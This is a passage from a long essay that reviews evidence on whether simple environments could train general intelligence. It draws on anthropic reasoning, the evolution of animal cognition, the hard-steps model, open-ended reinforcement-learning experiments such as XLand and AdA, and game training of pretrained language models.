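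Nobody can run this experiment, so it mostly shows what Ngo already believed. He was careful about the inference, though. When a reader summarised the argument as "elephants didn't evolve intelligence", Ngo replied that this fact alone tells us very little, since if elephants had evolved it first, they would now be wondering why primates had not. He was claiming that elephants *wouldn't* evolve it, which has to rest on what we know about elephants.

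### Counting ourselves as evidence

A small calculation shows how much depends on the way we count our own existence. Compare two hypotheses about worlds that are suitable for life. If intelligence is "common", half of them produce it. If it is "rare", one in a million does. Start by thinking the two equally probable, and update with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if common / probability of the evidence if rare)

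| Evidence | Probability if common | Probability if rare | Odds of common to rare, from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our world produced intelligence, counted as ordinary evidence | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 500,000 to 1 |
| Our world produced intelligence, given that observers always find this | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Crows make tools | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 to 1 |

The top row would be right if astronomers had picked a distant planet in advance and then discovered a civilisation on it. They could easily have found nothing, so they would learn a great deal from the discovery. Our own case seems different, because we could never have observed that our world had failed to produce us. On that view, our existence doesn't change the odds. Clever crows do change them, because people could have evolved on a planet without clever birds. The figures 0.6 and 0.2 are only illustrative, but the odds change whenever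 the two differ.

Philosophers disagree about which of the first two rows applies to us. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance of being there if it landed tails. So heads is now 100 times as probable as tails.

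Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you look at the room number, tails is 100 times as probable as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the odds end up even.

The two assumptions give different odds when applied to worlds. Self-sampling alone leaves the odds at 1 to 1 if the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, because every member comes from a successful world under either hypothesis. Adding self-indication multiplies the odds in favor of "common" by 500,000, because that hypothesis implies 500,000 times as many worlds with observers like us. This restores the result in the top row.

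Self-indication would therefore greatly help the argument from early humans, but accepting it has strange consequences. Shulman and Bostrom consider a version of "rare" in which only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds. Even if all other evidence favoured that version by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. A believer who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept these consequences, but I would not want a forecast about AI training to depend on them.

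The most favourable answer would support the stronger version of premise 3, in which natural environments often produce intelligence. But because that answer concerns planets, it would leave open whether a compact program can do the same.

### Clever animals on other branches

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the crow row avoids the dispute. Any step that intelligence requires must have evolved at least once among our ancestors, however unlikely it was, but it need not have evolved again in animals that are not our ancestors. When it has, biologists call this convergent evolution, and it is evidence that the step was not extraordinarily hard.

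The evidence that birds evolved complex cognition separately from mammals has become stronger. *Convergent evolution of complex cognition*, a review of experiments on crows, parrots and their relatives, reports abilities comparable to those of apes, including causal reasoning and planning. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes studies that followed developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The adult circuits looked much alike but formed at different times, in a different order and in different parts of the embryo. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved their circuits for complex thought separately. Some features do seem to be inherited from the common ancestor, including the neurons that inhibit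 other neurons and some stretches of DNA that guide brain development.

Octopuses are more distantly related to people. Shulman and Bostrom write that the last common ancestor of the two lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses use tools and solve puzzles.

Suppose intelligence is rare because one stage on the way to it is almost impossible. That stage could come before the common ancestor of crows and people, between that ancestor and an animal as clever as a crow, or after the crow's level. Tool-making crows are surprising only in the second case, so they are evidence against that case alone. Someone who gives that case a probability of two-thirds, and thinks crows would otherwise have a 0.6 chance of making tools, gets a probability of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 for tool-making crows, the figure in the table.

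Evidence from different clever animals also doesn't simply add up. Once crows have ruled out the middle stage, parrots hardly change the odds. Octopuses add something because their common ancestor with us is older, so they cover a longer stretch of evolution. But no number of crows or octopuses can provide evidence about what came before the earliest common ancestor, such as the first neurons. Nor can they provide evidence about the gap between a crow and a person, on which the argument about early humans depends heavily.

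Apparent convergence can mislead in other ways. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a crow's brain might work by methods that, like a chess program's search, cannot be extended to human-level thought. Separate lineages may also have benefited from the same lucky event. According to some old fossil estimates, brains grew little relative to bodies during the age of the dinosaurs and began to grow only after the asteroid impact that ended it. If so, crows, elephants and people may all owe their intelligence to that impact.

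A wider survey is less encouraging than the famous examples. In *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman (2024) compared 35 traits across 17 animal lineages and found complex brains and cognition in only three: vertebrates, the group that includes octopuses, and the group that includes insects. They link the evolution of these brains to sharp eyes and fast, controlled movement, which greatly increased the amount of information a brain had to process. Three independent origins are strong evidence that complex brains are not extremely improbable, but their absence from the other fourteen lineages is some evidence that a world full of food and predators does not reliably produce them.

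The absence of a second human-level species is harder to interpret. It might mean that the last step to human-level intelligence is very hard. But Shulman and Bostrom note that the first species to reach that level tends to take over the niche, and people have already driven many large animals extinct. So an intelligent species may usually find itself without equals even if the step is easy.

### Hard steps and a late arrival

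The timing of evolution provides a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared after a good part of the Earth's habitable period had passed. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence could be much shorter than a planet's habitable period, about the same, or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would probably find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it were about the same, that would be a coincidence, since nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the lifespan of a star. Carter concluded that it is typically far longer, so most planets never produce intelligence. On the few that do, intelligence has to evolve within the habitable period, and it tends to appear late.

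This became the hard-steps model. It assumes that intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time of step number m on the few planets where all n steps happen:

average time of step m = m × habitable lifetime / (n + 1)

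The steps come out evenly spaced. With a habitable lifetime of 5.6 billion years and five steps, they fall about 0.93 billion years apart, so the fifth comes at 4.67 billion years. People appeared when the Earth was about 4.6 billion years old.

The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain why steps of very different difficulty would be evenly spaced. In his example, each person has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails. In one of his successful runs, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, although their average times differ a hundredfold. Replacing the hardest lock with one that takes a million years on average would make no visible difference to the times in successful runs, because anyone who succeeded must still have opened it within the hour.

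Timing can limit the number of hard steps but cannot measure how hard they were. The time left after the last hard step is usually about as long as the gap between two steps. Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, and with high confidence at most one since our ancestors separated from the chimpanzees'. For anyone who hopes to reproduce the human part of evolution, this means selection effects cannot be hiding a long series of lucky accidents there, though they could be hiding a single accident, however improbable.

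*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) compares eight published lists of candidate hard steps. All eight include the origin of life and the origin of *Homo sapiens*. The other common candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, and multicellular animals. Researchers suspect that these steps were hard because each seems to have happened only once.

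Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. An innovation can look unique because the evidence of other cases has vanished. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once captured a photosynthetic bacterium and turned it into part of themselves, an event that eventually led to all plants. Then they found an amoeba whose ancestors had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if a similar lineage had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of it. Alternatively, the first lineage to make an innovation may have prevented a repeat by taking up all the room for it.

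On this account, people evolved late because Earth could not support them earlier. Mills and colleagues estimate that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only the last 9 per cent of Earth's history, about 400 million years. They do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

Mills and colleagues' explanation works better for the early steps than for the evolution of human intelligence. Low oxygen explains why human-like intelligence did not evolve a billion years ago, but not why it had not evolved by 200 million years ago. Watson makes a similar point, and counts the combination of traits that separates people from other animals as an unlikely step. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among our close relatives, and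 that our species eliminated the others. But those relatives would have started from nearly the same brain, body and way of life.

Watson accepts that the planet caused delays and adds them to the model. If D is the total waiting time after earlier steps, the average time of the last step becomes:

(n × habitable lifetime + D) / (n + 1)

Watson assumes that Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years and that people appeared 80 per cent of the way through. Without delays, the best fit is four hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of delay, it is between two and three steps, including the appearance of people. Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?*, another reply to Mills and colleagues, also keeps the hard-steps model, with roughly three to nine steps, or fewer if delays took up part of the time. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) argues for two real bottlenecks, the genetic code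 and symbolic language.

Astronomers may be able to settle part of this. If there are no hard steps, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen-rich atmospheres. Watson predicts that we will almost certainly not find them. Neither result would show how hard the step from ape to human was, which is the step that matters most here. If language was a bottleneck, even a perfect copy of the savannah, apes included, might almost never produce a generally intelligent agent.

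### Choosing the environment on purpose

A developer, unlike evolution, can choose an environment because it favours intelligence. Natural selection also favoured other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and it penalised clever animals when their brains used too much energy or took too long to mature. In very dangerous places, few animals lived long enough to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be more efficient to use an artificial environment quite unlike our ancestors', built to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving. A developer could also arrange a smooth series of harder tests, so that in the foraging game each improvement in prediction earned a little more than the last.

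This weakens the objection from the selection effect. If only one natural environment in a million leads to general intelligence, a developer choosing at random would need about a million attempts, but one who knew what to look for might need very few. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether informed choices would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰, or 10²⁵.

Ngo accepted that deliberate design makes a difference, but such design requires knowing which features matter, and his list of ancestral traits did not settle that. He also warned that the researchers who worked on chess were similarly confident they had found the right tasks, so a new candidate task needs some reason to think it will turn out differently.

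Developers can record when agents trained in a simulated world learn nothing general, whereas nobody is there to notice when evolution fails to produce intelligence on a planet. A record of many training attempts, including failures, would show how often simple environments work, which we cannot learn from our own existence.

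## Agents trained from scratch in open-ended environments

Since 2019, a few teams have trained agents from scratch in simulated worlds with varied problems. The best-known experiments predate 2025 and used networks far smaller than today's leading language models.

How much such an experiment proves depends on how the test differed from training. Researchers could give the agent new tasks under the same rules, change the rules, or take the agent out of the simulator and see whether it can learn to tidy a real room or add two numbers. Foragers' descendants did something like the last of these when they learned algebra, so a generally intelligent agent would have to do it too. Most of the evidence so far comes from new tasks under the same rules.

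### Hide-and-seek

The 2019 hide-and-seek experiment is the standard example of an autocurriculum, in which learners create increasingly hard problems for one another. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI put two teams of simulated players in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point at each step when no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, while the seekers' scoring was the reverse. At the start of each game, the seekers had to stand still while the hiders got ready. No player earned anything for touching a box.

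After about 25 million games, the hiders began dragging boxes together into a shelter and locking them in place. Around 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against the shelter and climb in, and the hiders soon began locking the ramps away first. By 380 million games, the seekers had found that a quirk in the simulated physics let a player pull along a box while standing on it, so they could ride a box up to the shelter and jump in. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building, the last new strategy Baker and colleagues reported.

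"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also tested whether agents trained on hide-and-seek had learned anything more general. It retrained them on five other tasks that involved counting, remembering and building, and compared them with networks that had never played. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and performed better in the end on three of the five tasks, but not by a wide margin. Hundreds of millions of games had made them skilled at using boxes but helped only modestly with other tasks.

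### Millions of tasks in XLand

Two years later DeepMind varied the game as well as the opponent. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) described XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional arenas and games to play in them. An arena is a grid of floors, walls and ramps, and even a 9-by-9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. The program scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours around the arena. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or a rival for three seconds.

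A game gives each player a goal built from a few relations, such as holding, seeing, being near or being on something, which the program joins with "and", "or" and "not". One goal might be "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent". Hide-and-seek is a very short game in this language of goals. By the researchers' count, the language can express more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

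An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a point for each step on which its goal is satisfied. It receives the view from its own position and a description of its goal, but not the other players' goals or its own score.

Training went as follows:

1. The program generated a task at random, consisting of an arena, a game and the other players.
2. The agent played the task ten times, and so did a dummy player that acted at random. The program kept the task only if the agent seldom scored very high, the agent nearly always beat the dummy, and the dummy scored badly. This removed tasks that were too easy or too hard.
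3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the agent on the tasks that remained.
4. Several agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds for step 2. When one agent was clearly better than another across a wide range of tasks, a copy of it replaced the weaker one, with slightly altered thresholds.
5. After some days, a new generation of networks started from random settings. At first they trained partly to imitate the best agent of the previous generation, a technique called distillation. That older agent also joined the pool of opponents.

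Early on, agents tended to stop moving things once they had earned a point, because any further change might lose it. For the first two generations, the researchers therefore rewarded an agent for reaching its goal, then for undoing what it had done, then for reaching the goal again.

The variety of XLand was not enough by itself. With the task filter and the altered reward, an agent earned at least some points on 84 per cent of test tasks after 16 billion steps. Without either, it learned nothing useful. Agents also did worse when the researchers removed a part of the network designed to weigh each "or" option in a goal separately. So although the agents started from random settings, their designers had built in some knowledge of how XLand's goals work.

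According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the fifth and last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 arenas, for a total of 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps. At 900 steps per two minutes, that is about 850 years of play.

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on arenas and games that they had kept out of training. It scored on 95 per cent of these tasks, which required only one successful step in 900. The remaining tasks were impossible even for a person, for example because the agent had to make an opponent pick something up. On 42 hand-designed test games, the agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900.

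Some of the agent's behaviour was impressive. In one game it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor in an arena with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab and walked up it. In another game it had to place a purple cube near two other cubes while keeping those two apart. It moved the cubes around for most of a minute and stopped when the arrangement was right, although it received no signal that it was scoring. Successive versions of the agent also got better at hide-and-seek, improving alternately at hiding and seeking, even though they had never trained on the game or against one another.

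The failures show how closely the agent's habits depended on the training arenas:

- In some hand-made games a chasm lay between the agent and its target, and the agent had to build a ramp across. It walked in and got stuck. No training arena had contained a pit without a way out.
- The agent could sometimes build one ramp, but it failed when it had to build several to climb several floors.
- In one game the other player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent had to get that player onto a particular floor. It only had to walk there. It never found this out, because it did not experiment with how the other player behaved.

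The agent then practised individual hand-made games for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes of computing and amounted to five months of play. It learned to lead the other player to the right floor. Its average score over a selection of these games rose from 39 to 77 per cent of the maximum, while networks that started from scratch and got the same practice reached 9 per cent and mostly scored nothing. This benefit was much larger than the one from hide-and-seek, which is good evidence that varied tasks produce more transfer than one demanding game. However, the new tasks used the same physics, objects and language of goals as the training tasks.

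### AdA and hidden rules

DeepMind's next version of XLand, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), also gave each game its own "production rules". When a rule's condition is met, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, those objects disappear and others take their place. The program can hide the rules wholly or partly from the agent. The agent may then have to combine objects to see what happens, and a wrong combination can use up something it needs.

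The agent, AdA, had up to six attempts at each training task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The arena reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory of earlier attempts until the task ended. Its network weights stayed fixed during testing, so any improvement between attempts had to come from memory. This makes AdA a clear case of an inner loop trained by an outer loop.

AdA improved with more attempts on over 80 per cent of 1,000 tasks it had never seen. In one hand-made task, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. AdA tried different pairs in its first attempts. Once it had found the right one, it went straight to those objects and took a shorter path. Given eight attempts, it did nearly as well as a version that had trained on the test tasks.

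Bauer and colleagues also gave 30 hand-made tasks to human players. People and AdA both scored higher with more attempts, and AdA improved at least as steeply. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which seldom came up in training. AdA solved some that people could not, probably because those tasks needed very precise control.

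The claim that AdA "learns as fast as a human" needs qualification. The human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA had also practised for 100 billion steps with the simulator's controls, colours and kinds of rule, and the people had no comparable experience. The study does show that training from scratch can produce an agent that experiments sensibly and learns within minutes when it does not know the rules. Before 2023, few people would have called that likely on such a scale.

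The study also measured what made AdA better:

| What the researchers changed | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main network | 6 million to 265 million adjustable settings | Larger was better, especially on the hardest tasks and with many attempts. For a fixed amount of computation, the largest was not always the best choice. |
| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer was better, even when the shorter memory already covered the whole task. |
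| Number of tasks to draw on | 200 million or 25 billion | More was better, and large networks gained the most. They seem to have overfitted the smaller pool. |
| Complexity of tasks | Simpler or more complex sets of the same size | Simple tasks could limit the gain from a larger network. |

The last two rows are relevant to whether the environment can be simple. With enough computation an agent can outgrow its environment, and 200 million tasks were too few for a network tiny by the standards of language models. Bauer and colleagues suggested that going further might require worlds with other learners, whose complexity has no fixed limit.

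The outer loop also limited how long AdA kept learning. After training with at most six attempts per task, it stopped improving at about 13 attempts. When trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory, it kept improving for more than half an hour. Children keep learning for years, and nobody has shown that training on short tasks produces a learner that does the same.

AdA faced new rules, but every production rule had the same form: some objects vanish and others appear. A world where objects rust, or where prices rise when everyone wants the same thing, would have tested it much harder. DeepMind's later agents for virtual worlds, such as SIMA 2, start from models already trained on human data, so AdA remains the high point of work on training agents from scratch.

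### Watching others, and starting again

Anyone who thinks that culture made people intelligent will object that XLand's agents had no one to learn from. Several experiments have added teachers.

AdA could learn from a demonstration, although it had never trained with one. Bauer and colleagues let an expert agent control AdA's character during the first attempt, while AdA saw what the character saw. However many attempts followed, AdA did better than it did without the demonstration, but it did not match the expert.

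In 2023 Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to learn by watching. The agents had to visit coloured spheres in an order that only an expert player knew. With five spheres there are 24 possible circuits, and a wrong visit lost points, so finding the order alone was slow and lowered the score. An agent that followed the expert could learn the order from one demonstration. In training the expert sometimes vanished partway through, so the agent had to remember the route. The agents also got an extra training signal for keeping track of where the expert was, and the worlds became harder as the agents improved. Although they had never trained on human data, the agents could copy human players in worlds they had not seen, and they kept to the route after the human left.

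These agents learned only what the expert already knew, so knowledge was passed on but did not accumulate. In 2024 Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested whether it could accumulate over generations. Each new generation started with either an empty memory or random network weights, and its agents could both watch an agent from the previous generation and explore for themselves. The tasks were to remember a sequence, visit goals in the right order and find short routes between points. Later generations did better than earlier ones, and they outperformed single agents that had as much experience as all the generations combined.

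Generations may have an advantage over one long-lived learner because artificial agents seem to age in one respect. Rohin Shah had argued that they need generations less than people do because they don't age. Bauer and colleagues trained a network for 25 billion steps, then started an identical one that at first imitated it. The second network did much better than the first, even when they counted the first one's experience toward the second's total. They guess that a network picks up poor ways of representing the world early in training and can't easily shed them, whereas a beginner with a good teacher never acquires them. If so, replacing a network with a new one that learns from it is useful even if the old one could in principle run forever.

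The cultures in these experiments were very small, however. Each task had a best answer, and once a generation had found it, there was nothing more to pass on. None of the experiments reproduced the process in which a society's solutions create new problems.

### A low ceiling

In their 2024 paper on Autoverse, the system that evolves the rules of tile games, Earle and Togelius wrote that open-ended learning in virtual worlds had produced interesting results but "generally stops at a rather low capability ceiling". They suggested two causes. The worlds may offer too little to learn, since even a capable and motivated agent would learn little in an empty white room. An agent starting from scratch may also never stumble on its first reward.

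Their verdict is a judgement about the field, not a measurement, but the DeepMind results support both causes. AdA's larger networks gained less from simple tasks, and XLand's agents learned nothing without help finding tasks they could start on. Earle and Togelius addressed the second cause by having a search program play each generated game and training a network to imitate its best moves, after which reinforcement learning could continue the training. At the imitation stage, networks given a game's rules scored 166 on average on unfamiliar games, and networks without the rules scored 152. The margin of error on each score was about 16, so the difference is at most weak evidence that the rules helped.

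Kinetix, which Michael Matthews, Michael Beukman and colleagues released in late 2024, generates puzzles from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters in a two-dimensional world with realistic physics. The aim is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, but a puzzle may involve a walking robot, a car or a catapult. After tens of billions of training steps on random puzzles, an agent could solve some human-designed puzzles it had never seen. With further practice on hard puzzles, it could learn to solve some that an agent starting from scratch never solved. XLand showed the same pattern, but Kinetix takes much less computation to run. The test puzzles again followed the same rules as the training puzzles.

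*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute that used no rewards. Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and colleagues filled a grid with thousands of agents, each with a small neural network, that had to find food and water to survive. Agents that gathered enough reproduced, and random mutations altered their offspring's networks, which did not learn in any other way.

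Where food lay far from water, agents with a built-in compass evolved long trips between the two. Fighting over resources also depended on what the agents could sense. The size of the world mattered as much, because in small worlds a useful behaviour might appear and then disappear through bad luck or a harmful mutation, whereas a large population could recover. One of the larger grids was 1,024 squares on each side and held 10,000 agents.

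Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the original argument because it uses natural selection in a world with short rules. It produced foraging, but nothing near general intelligence. The networks evolved but did not learn during their lives, so the experiment had an outer loop but no inner loop. Walsman does not present the work as a way to engineer AI, and says the team does not know whether a virtual octopus would need a whole planet or a small, well-designed world.

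### Language models that write the worlds

If the worlds are too poor, one remedy is to have a language model make richer ones. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) give Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of a game, and it writes the game as a program in which agents can train immediately. They made copies of 24 established games, then variants of some. One variant of the brick-breaking game Breakout has three balls in play at once. In a variant of another game, a bird that normally flies through gaps between obstacles has to drop through a hoop.

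On a machine with four graphics processors, PlayTrain agents trained at about 1.07 million steps a second. At that rate, the 200 billion steps of an XLand agent would take a little over two days, compared with about 46 days at the 50,000 steps a second that Stooke and colleagues reported. The comparison favors PlayTrain because its games are two-dimensional and its networks small, but the computation needed to run a simple world is clearly falling. Although PlayTrain is a convenient source of new rules, Truong and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game. They have not yet trained one agent on thousands of games and tested it on others.

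Other teams use language models to choose or adjust tasks. XLand's filter used only scores, which can mislead. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) gives an example from the battle game StarCraft, in which a team of agents gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to a single enemy. The team's win rate was zero, so a score-based method could easily have judged the task too hard. Pantè and colleagues instead used a model that can interpret video to review the match and pick the next task. The model recommended more practice on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80 per cent. In their experiments, this method trained agents better than score-based methods did, and better than the same model working from text alone.

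Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, did something similar with simulated homes. An agent that could find the fridge in one flat often failed after the furniture was moved. Their system shows a language model the path the agent took, asks it what went wrong, and has it rearrange the furniture to make that weakness matter more, for instance by narrowing a passage. This is a proof of concept, and they have not yet trained an agent on the rearranged homes.

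These methods bring human knowledge back in through the environment. An agent in a PlayTrain game may start from random weights and never see text, but the model that wrote the game learned what makes a good game from a vast amount of human writing. This does not matter if the question is whether an agent can become intelligent through its own experience, but if the goal is to do without human text, someone has to show that an environment made without help from a pretrained model can be rich enough.

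### Leaving the simulator

An agent trained in simulation can work in the real world. In 2019 OpenAI trained a network entirely in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. As the network improved, the training varied conditions such as friction and cube size more widely. The physical hand then solved a moderately scrambled cube in about 60 per cent of attempts and the hardest scrambles in about 20 per cent. A standard algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the network supplied only the dexterity, and its task was the same in the real world as in simulation.

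Stooke, Bauer and their colleagues did not test their agents outside XLand, and probably could not have done so directly. AdA receives pictures of coloured blocks, goals in an artificial code and a description of the rules, and it can only respond with movements, so nobody can ask it a question about arithmetic. This does not prove that it lacks the capacity, just as a forager's inability to count does not prove that she could not learn.

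The fair test would resemble sending the forager's child to school. Researchers would connect the trained network to a new kind of input, teach it arithmetic or reading, and see whether it learned faster than a fresh network of the same size. The cellular-automaton models of Zhang and colleagues and the model in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* were tested in roughly this way, but they only predicted sequences. For agents that act in a world, the published comparisons with fresh networks, such as those in XLand and Kinetix, stayed inside the simulator where the agents were trained.

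### Ineffable Intelligence

The largest current investment in training from scratch is in Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reported in January that he had left DeepMind. Three months later, the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (2026) calls this the largest seed investment ever in Europe.

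Huang and Lin, of the investment firm Sequoia, which has backed the company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it is building a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs. They describe the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They hope that such a system could rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund that has also invested, writes of agents that discover new knowledge for themselves.

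This is very close to the conclusion of the argument from early humans, except that the company hasn't promised that the world will be simple. Huang and Lin say only that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". They don't describe that world, and Clune expected building such a world to be the hardest part. A superlearner might also need others to communicate with in order to rediscover language, as the deaf children in Managua did.

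Silver's record is the best reason to take the plan seriously. AlphaZero reached superhuman play without any human games, which many people had doubted was possible. But it practised under perfect rules against an opponent that was always its equal, and nobody has yet found an equivalent of either for science or language. Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on XLand, is one of the six cofounders who joined Silver in September, so Ineffable has direct experience of where such agents got stuck.

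David Silver's company has no results to judge yet. In June, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a deal for computing power and described the company as having no product. The company's announcements since then have been about people and money. Richard Sutton's company, Oak Lab, also wants agents to learn from their own experience, but Sutton has doubts about simulators, so the two companies may disagree about premise 4.

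## Simple games for models that have already learned from human text

David Silver's company wants to do without human text, but nearly every leading AI system is trained on it first and in environments afterwards. Several teams have measured how much simple games such as Snake can add at that later stage.

### Text as an inheritance

A pretrained model begins its practice with knowledge that no single learner could have worked out, including several languages, algebra, programming and many examples of people planning, arguing and checking their work. A forager's child got the equivalent from the adults of her group. If cumulative culture made people generally intelligent, pretraining may supply the same ingredient. That would explain why models trained on text can discuss almost anything, while AdA, trained from scratch, can only move coloured blocks around.

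The comparison has limits, because a child inherits the culture of one group. A language model learns from people in most of the world's literate societies, which is a broader inheritance than any person has ever had. That inheritance also has gaps, because people never wrote down much of what they knew. A skilled knapper could describe how to strike flint, for example, but no one could become a knapper just by reading the description.

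Children also learn from people who react to them. An adult who sees that a child has misunderstood can explain again, or let her try and then correct her, whereas pretraining text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

Pretraining also differs from cultural learning in Henrich's model, where learners try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting whatever comes next, whoever wrote it, so the model has to learn both how a weak student's proof goes wrong and the correct method a professor would use. It can then continue in either style, and it may often pick the worse one. Practice with a reward could help a great deal just by making the model more likely to use methods that work.

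### A hundred small games

GlyphBench, from September 2026, is the broadest of these tests. Creus Castanyer and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-4B, a pretrained model with four billion adjustable settings, which is small by current standards. It practised 100 games, including mazes, dungeon crawls, survival games and simplified arcade classics. The model received each screen as a grid of text characters, with a legend explaining which symbol stood for water, which for a tree, and so on. It wrote out its reasoning and named an action, and the program returned the next grid. A game lasted at most 512 actions, and its total reward was between −1 and 1.

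For each update, the model made 32 attempts at each of 32 games. The training procedure then gave every attempt a score:

advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the 32 attempts at that game

Training made everything the model had written in above-average attempts, including its reasoning, more probable, and everything in below-average attempts less probable. After 100 updates, the average reward on new layouts of the same games had risen from 0.012 to 0.319. The whole run used at most 52 million moves, while an XLand agent took 200 billion steps, nearly 4,000 times as many. The model presumably needed so few moves because it had already read about keys, doors and walls, though each move required far more computation because the model wrote out its reasoning.

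Creus Castanyer and colleagues then tested the model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of problems that a program generates and checks. They used 31 kinds of problem, including algebra, geometry, networks and grid-pattern puzzles. For comparison, they trained copies of the same starting model in the same way on 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. The game-trained model answered 63.48 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 62.29 per cent for the mathematics-trained model, 58.98 per cent for the code-trained model and 56.04 per cent for the starting model without this training.

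A gain of more than seven points from games is impressive, and it extended to problems that do not resemble games. In a test with a shorter limit on answer length, accuracy on the 23 kinds of problem outside Reasoning Gym's own games category rose from 48.52 to 58.12 per cent.

The game-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained model is much less certain. The mathematics-trained model did better when answers had to be short, and at a medium length the two were too close to tell apart. The mathematics-trained model was also at a disadvantage because it practised the same 100 problems repeatedly, while the games kept generating new layouts. Each kind of practice had only one training run, so the 1.19-point difference could reverse if the training were repeated.

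Part of the improvement may also come from answering more concisely. The starting model reached the length limit before finishing in 22.55 per cent of its answers, and the game-trained model in 6.54 per cent. Practice on mathematics and code also reduced unfinished answers, so this can't by itself explain the differences between the three.

The other tests showed no clear benefit. The game-trained model scored 78.42 per cent on 183 problems from recent mathematics competitions, and the starting model scored 78.55. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested the models on two sets of real software bugs. After game training, the share of bugs fixed fell from 9.60 to 7.20 per cent on one set and rose from 7.99 to 8.85 per cent on the other, and either change could be due to chance. Reasoning Gym's problems, like small games, have explicit rules and require little background knowledge. Competition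 mathematics and software repair draw on much more specialised knowledge, which the games did not provide.

### Snake, rotated objects and logic puzzles

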